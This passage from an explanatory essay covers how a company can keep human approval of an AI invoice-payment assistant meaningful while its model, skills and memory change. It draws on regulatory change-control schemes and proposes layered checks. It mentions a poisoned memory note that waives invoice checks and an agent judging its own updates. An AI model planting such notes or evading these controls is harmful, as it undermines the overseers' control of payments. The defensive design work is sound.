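Memory is the most difficult case. Zhang and Zhang judge a change by whether it can influence a protected action, not by whether any bytes have changed. The note "this supplier puts the total on page two" helps the assistant do its job, but "this supplier's invoices don't need checking" is a new payment policy. Both are short sentences in the same file, and a program can't reliably tell them apart. It seems safer to assume that some bad notes will get through and to rely on limits outside the agent, such as a fixed bank account for each supplier.

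If the agent rewrites its skills every day, the finance manager can't realistically review each version. Automated tests could do most of the reviewing, as long as they use fresh invoices for each version. None of this has much experimental support yet. Shajari tested what happens when somebody replaces the model, but not what happens when an agent learns while it works.

### How regulators handle products that change

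Regulators have faced a similar problem with medical devices, AI systems and cars, whose makers keep updating the software after approval.

| Rules | What the approval covers | What can change without a new approval | What triggers a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| US change control plans for medical devices | An AI-enabled device and a plan for changing it | Changes that follow the plan | A significant change outside the plan |
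| EU AI Act | A high-risk AI system used for a stated purpose | Changes that the provider planned for in the first assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | A type of vehicle and, separately, the manufacturer's process for updates | Updates that don't affect the vehicle's type approval | An update that does affect it |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a plan for future changes with their original application. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan, the maker doesn't need a further application for each change in it. Without a plan, makers would have to apply again each time they wanted to change a device significantly, according to *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery. The FDA's *Marketing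 Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact.

The finance manager could approve a similar plan for the assistant. The plan might let the company move to a newer model from the same provider if that model handles 300 fresh invoices without a mistake, works for a week without sending payments, and gets no new powers. The manager would approve the plan once, and the grant would stay valid through each update that met the plan's conditions.

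Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" ends a system's approval. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), this is a change that the first assessment didn't foresee or plan for and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The Act then requires a new assessment, even if only the current user will keep using the system (European Commission, *Article 43*). A change of operating system or software architecture, for example, may affect compliance (European Commission, *Recital 128*). Changes to systems that keep learning are exempt if the provider specified and assessed them in advance.

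The test can be hard to apply. CERRE, a think tank that received support or input for this work from members including Apple and Microsoft, describes a shop that uses an AI system to rank job applicants. If the shop starts using it to judge existing staff for promotion and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the vendor replaces the underlying model and the accuracy changes, or if the shop just lowers the score needed for an interview. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines in June 2026. EU legislators have postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

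CERRE also shows how an approved change to one system can disrupt another. In its example, one AI system in a hospital estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. When the maker of the first system improves it under an approved plan, the meaning of its risk scores changes slightly, so the alarm system may work less well even though nobody has changed it. The accounts assistant could have the same problem if an update to the invoice-scanning program changed how it reports doubtful digits.

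UN Regulation No. 156, which covers vehicle software updates, requires approval of a manufacturer's update process as well as of each vehicle type. The certificate for the manufacturer's update management system is valid for at most three years. The manufacturer must determine whether an update affects any approved system and keep records of the software versions. If an update leads to an extended or new type approval, the manufacturer must also change the identification number of the relevant software.

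All these rules rely heavily on the maker to judge whether a change is within the approval, even though the maker benefits from deciding that it is. Makers also have some freedom to choose how much the first approval covers, and CERRE points out that a broader first assessment under the AI Act leaves fewer changes needing another one. There is some protection because regulators can inspect the maker's records and hold it responsible for a wrong decision. An agent that rewrites itself can't bear that responsibility, so someone else should decide whether its changes follow the plan.

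### A layered grant for the accounts assistant

The company can now build one grant from several bindings. The finance manager approves the ceiling, the supplier list and the plan for updates. Programs check everything else and prompt the manager only when a check fails or a payment exceeds the standing limits.

| Layer | What it catches | When a person has to approve again |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's own login, with a named owner | Impostors and subagents that don't have their own permission | When the assistant gets a new owner or a new subagent |
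| Hashes of the prompt, harness and protected files, the tool publisher's key, and the model's name | Tampered files, unsigned tools and announced model changes | When an update falls outside the plan |
| Tests on fresh invoices after every update and once a month | Large drops in the assistant's judgement | When it fails |
| A separate capability for each supplier, with a fixed bank account | A fraudster's account number on an invoice | For each new supplier or changed account |
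| A $500 limit per invoice and a monthly total | Split invoices and runaway spending | When the assistant reaches the monthly total |
| Exact approval for each invoice over $500 | A changed amount or payee | For every such payment |
| A recheck as the money leaves | Blocked suppliers, invoices already paid and outdated authority | When the recheck fails and someone still wants to pay |
| A daily comparison with the bank statement | Missing, repeated or incorrect payments | When the records differ |

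Routine repairs signed with the publisher's key need no new approval, but the manager must approve any update that requires more access. The checks on files and models apply to each new version. The supplier accounts, the limits and the final recheck apply to every payment, whichever version sends it.

Suppose the company receives 300 invoices in a month. Fifteen are for more than $500, three suppliers are new or have changed banks, and one tool update requires more access. The manager would make 19 decisions, compared with 300 if every payment needed approval. In this invented example, most of the decisions would concern large payments and supplier changes, where a careful look is most useful. With so few decisions, the manager would also have time to phone each supplier that reports a new account.

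The company would still miss some changes or notice them late. If the payment tool runs on its operator's server, the operator could start copying invoices to another company. If the provider replaces the model without announcing it, the company may not find out until the next monthly test, and a small decline might not show up even then. The supplier capabilities and the monthly total would limit how much money the company could lose in the meantime, but they wouldn't protect the contents of its invoices.

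A $480 invoice from a listed supplier for paper that never arrived would also pass every layer. Accounts departments commonly guard against this by matching each invoice to an order and a delivery record. The company could add that match to the final recheck, as long as the assistant can't edit the delivery records. The manager would then hear only about invoices that don't match.
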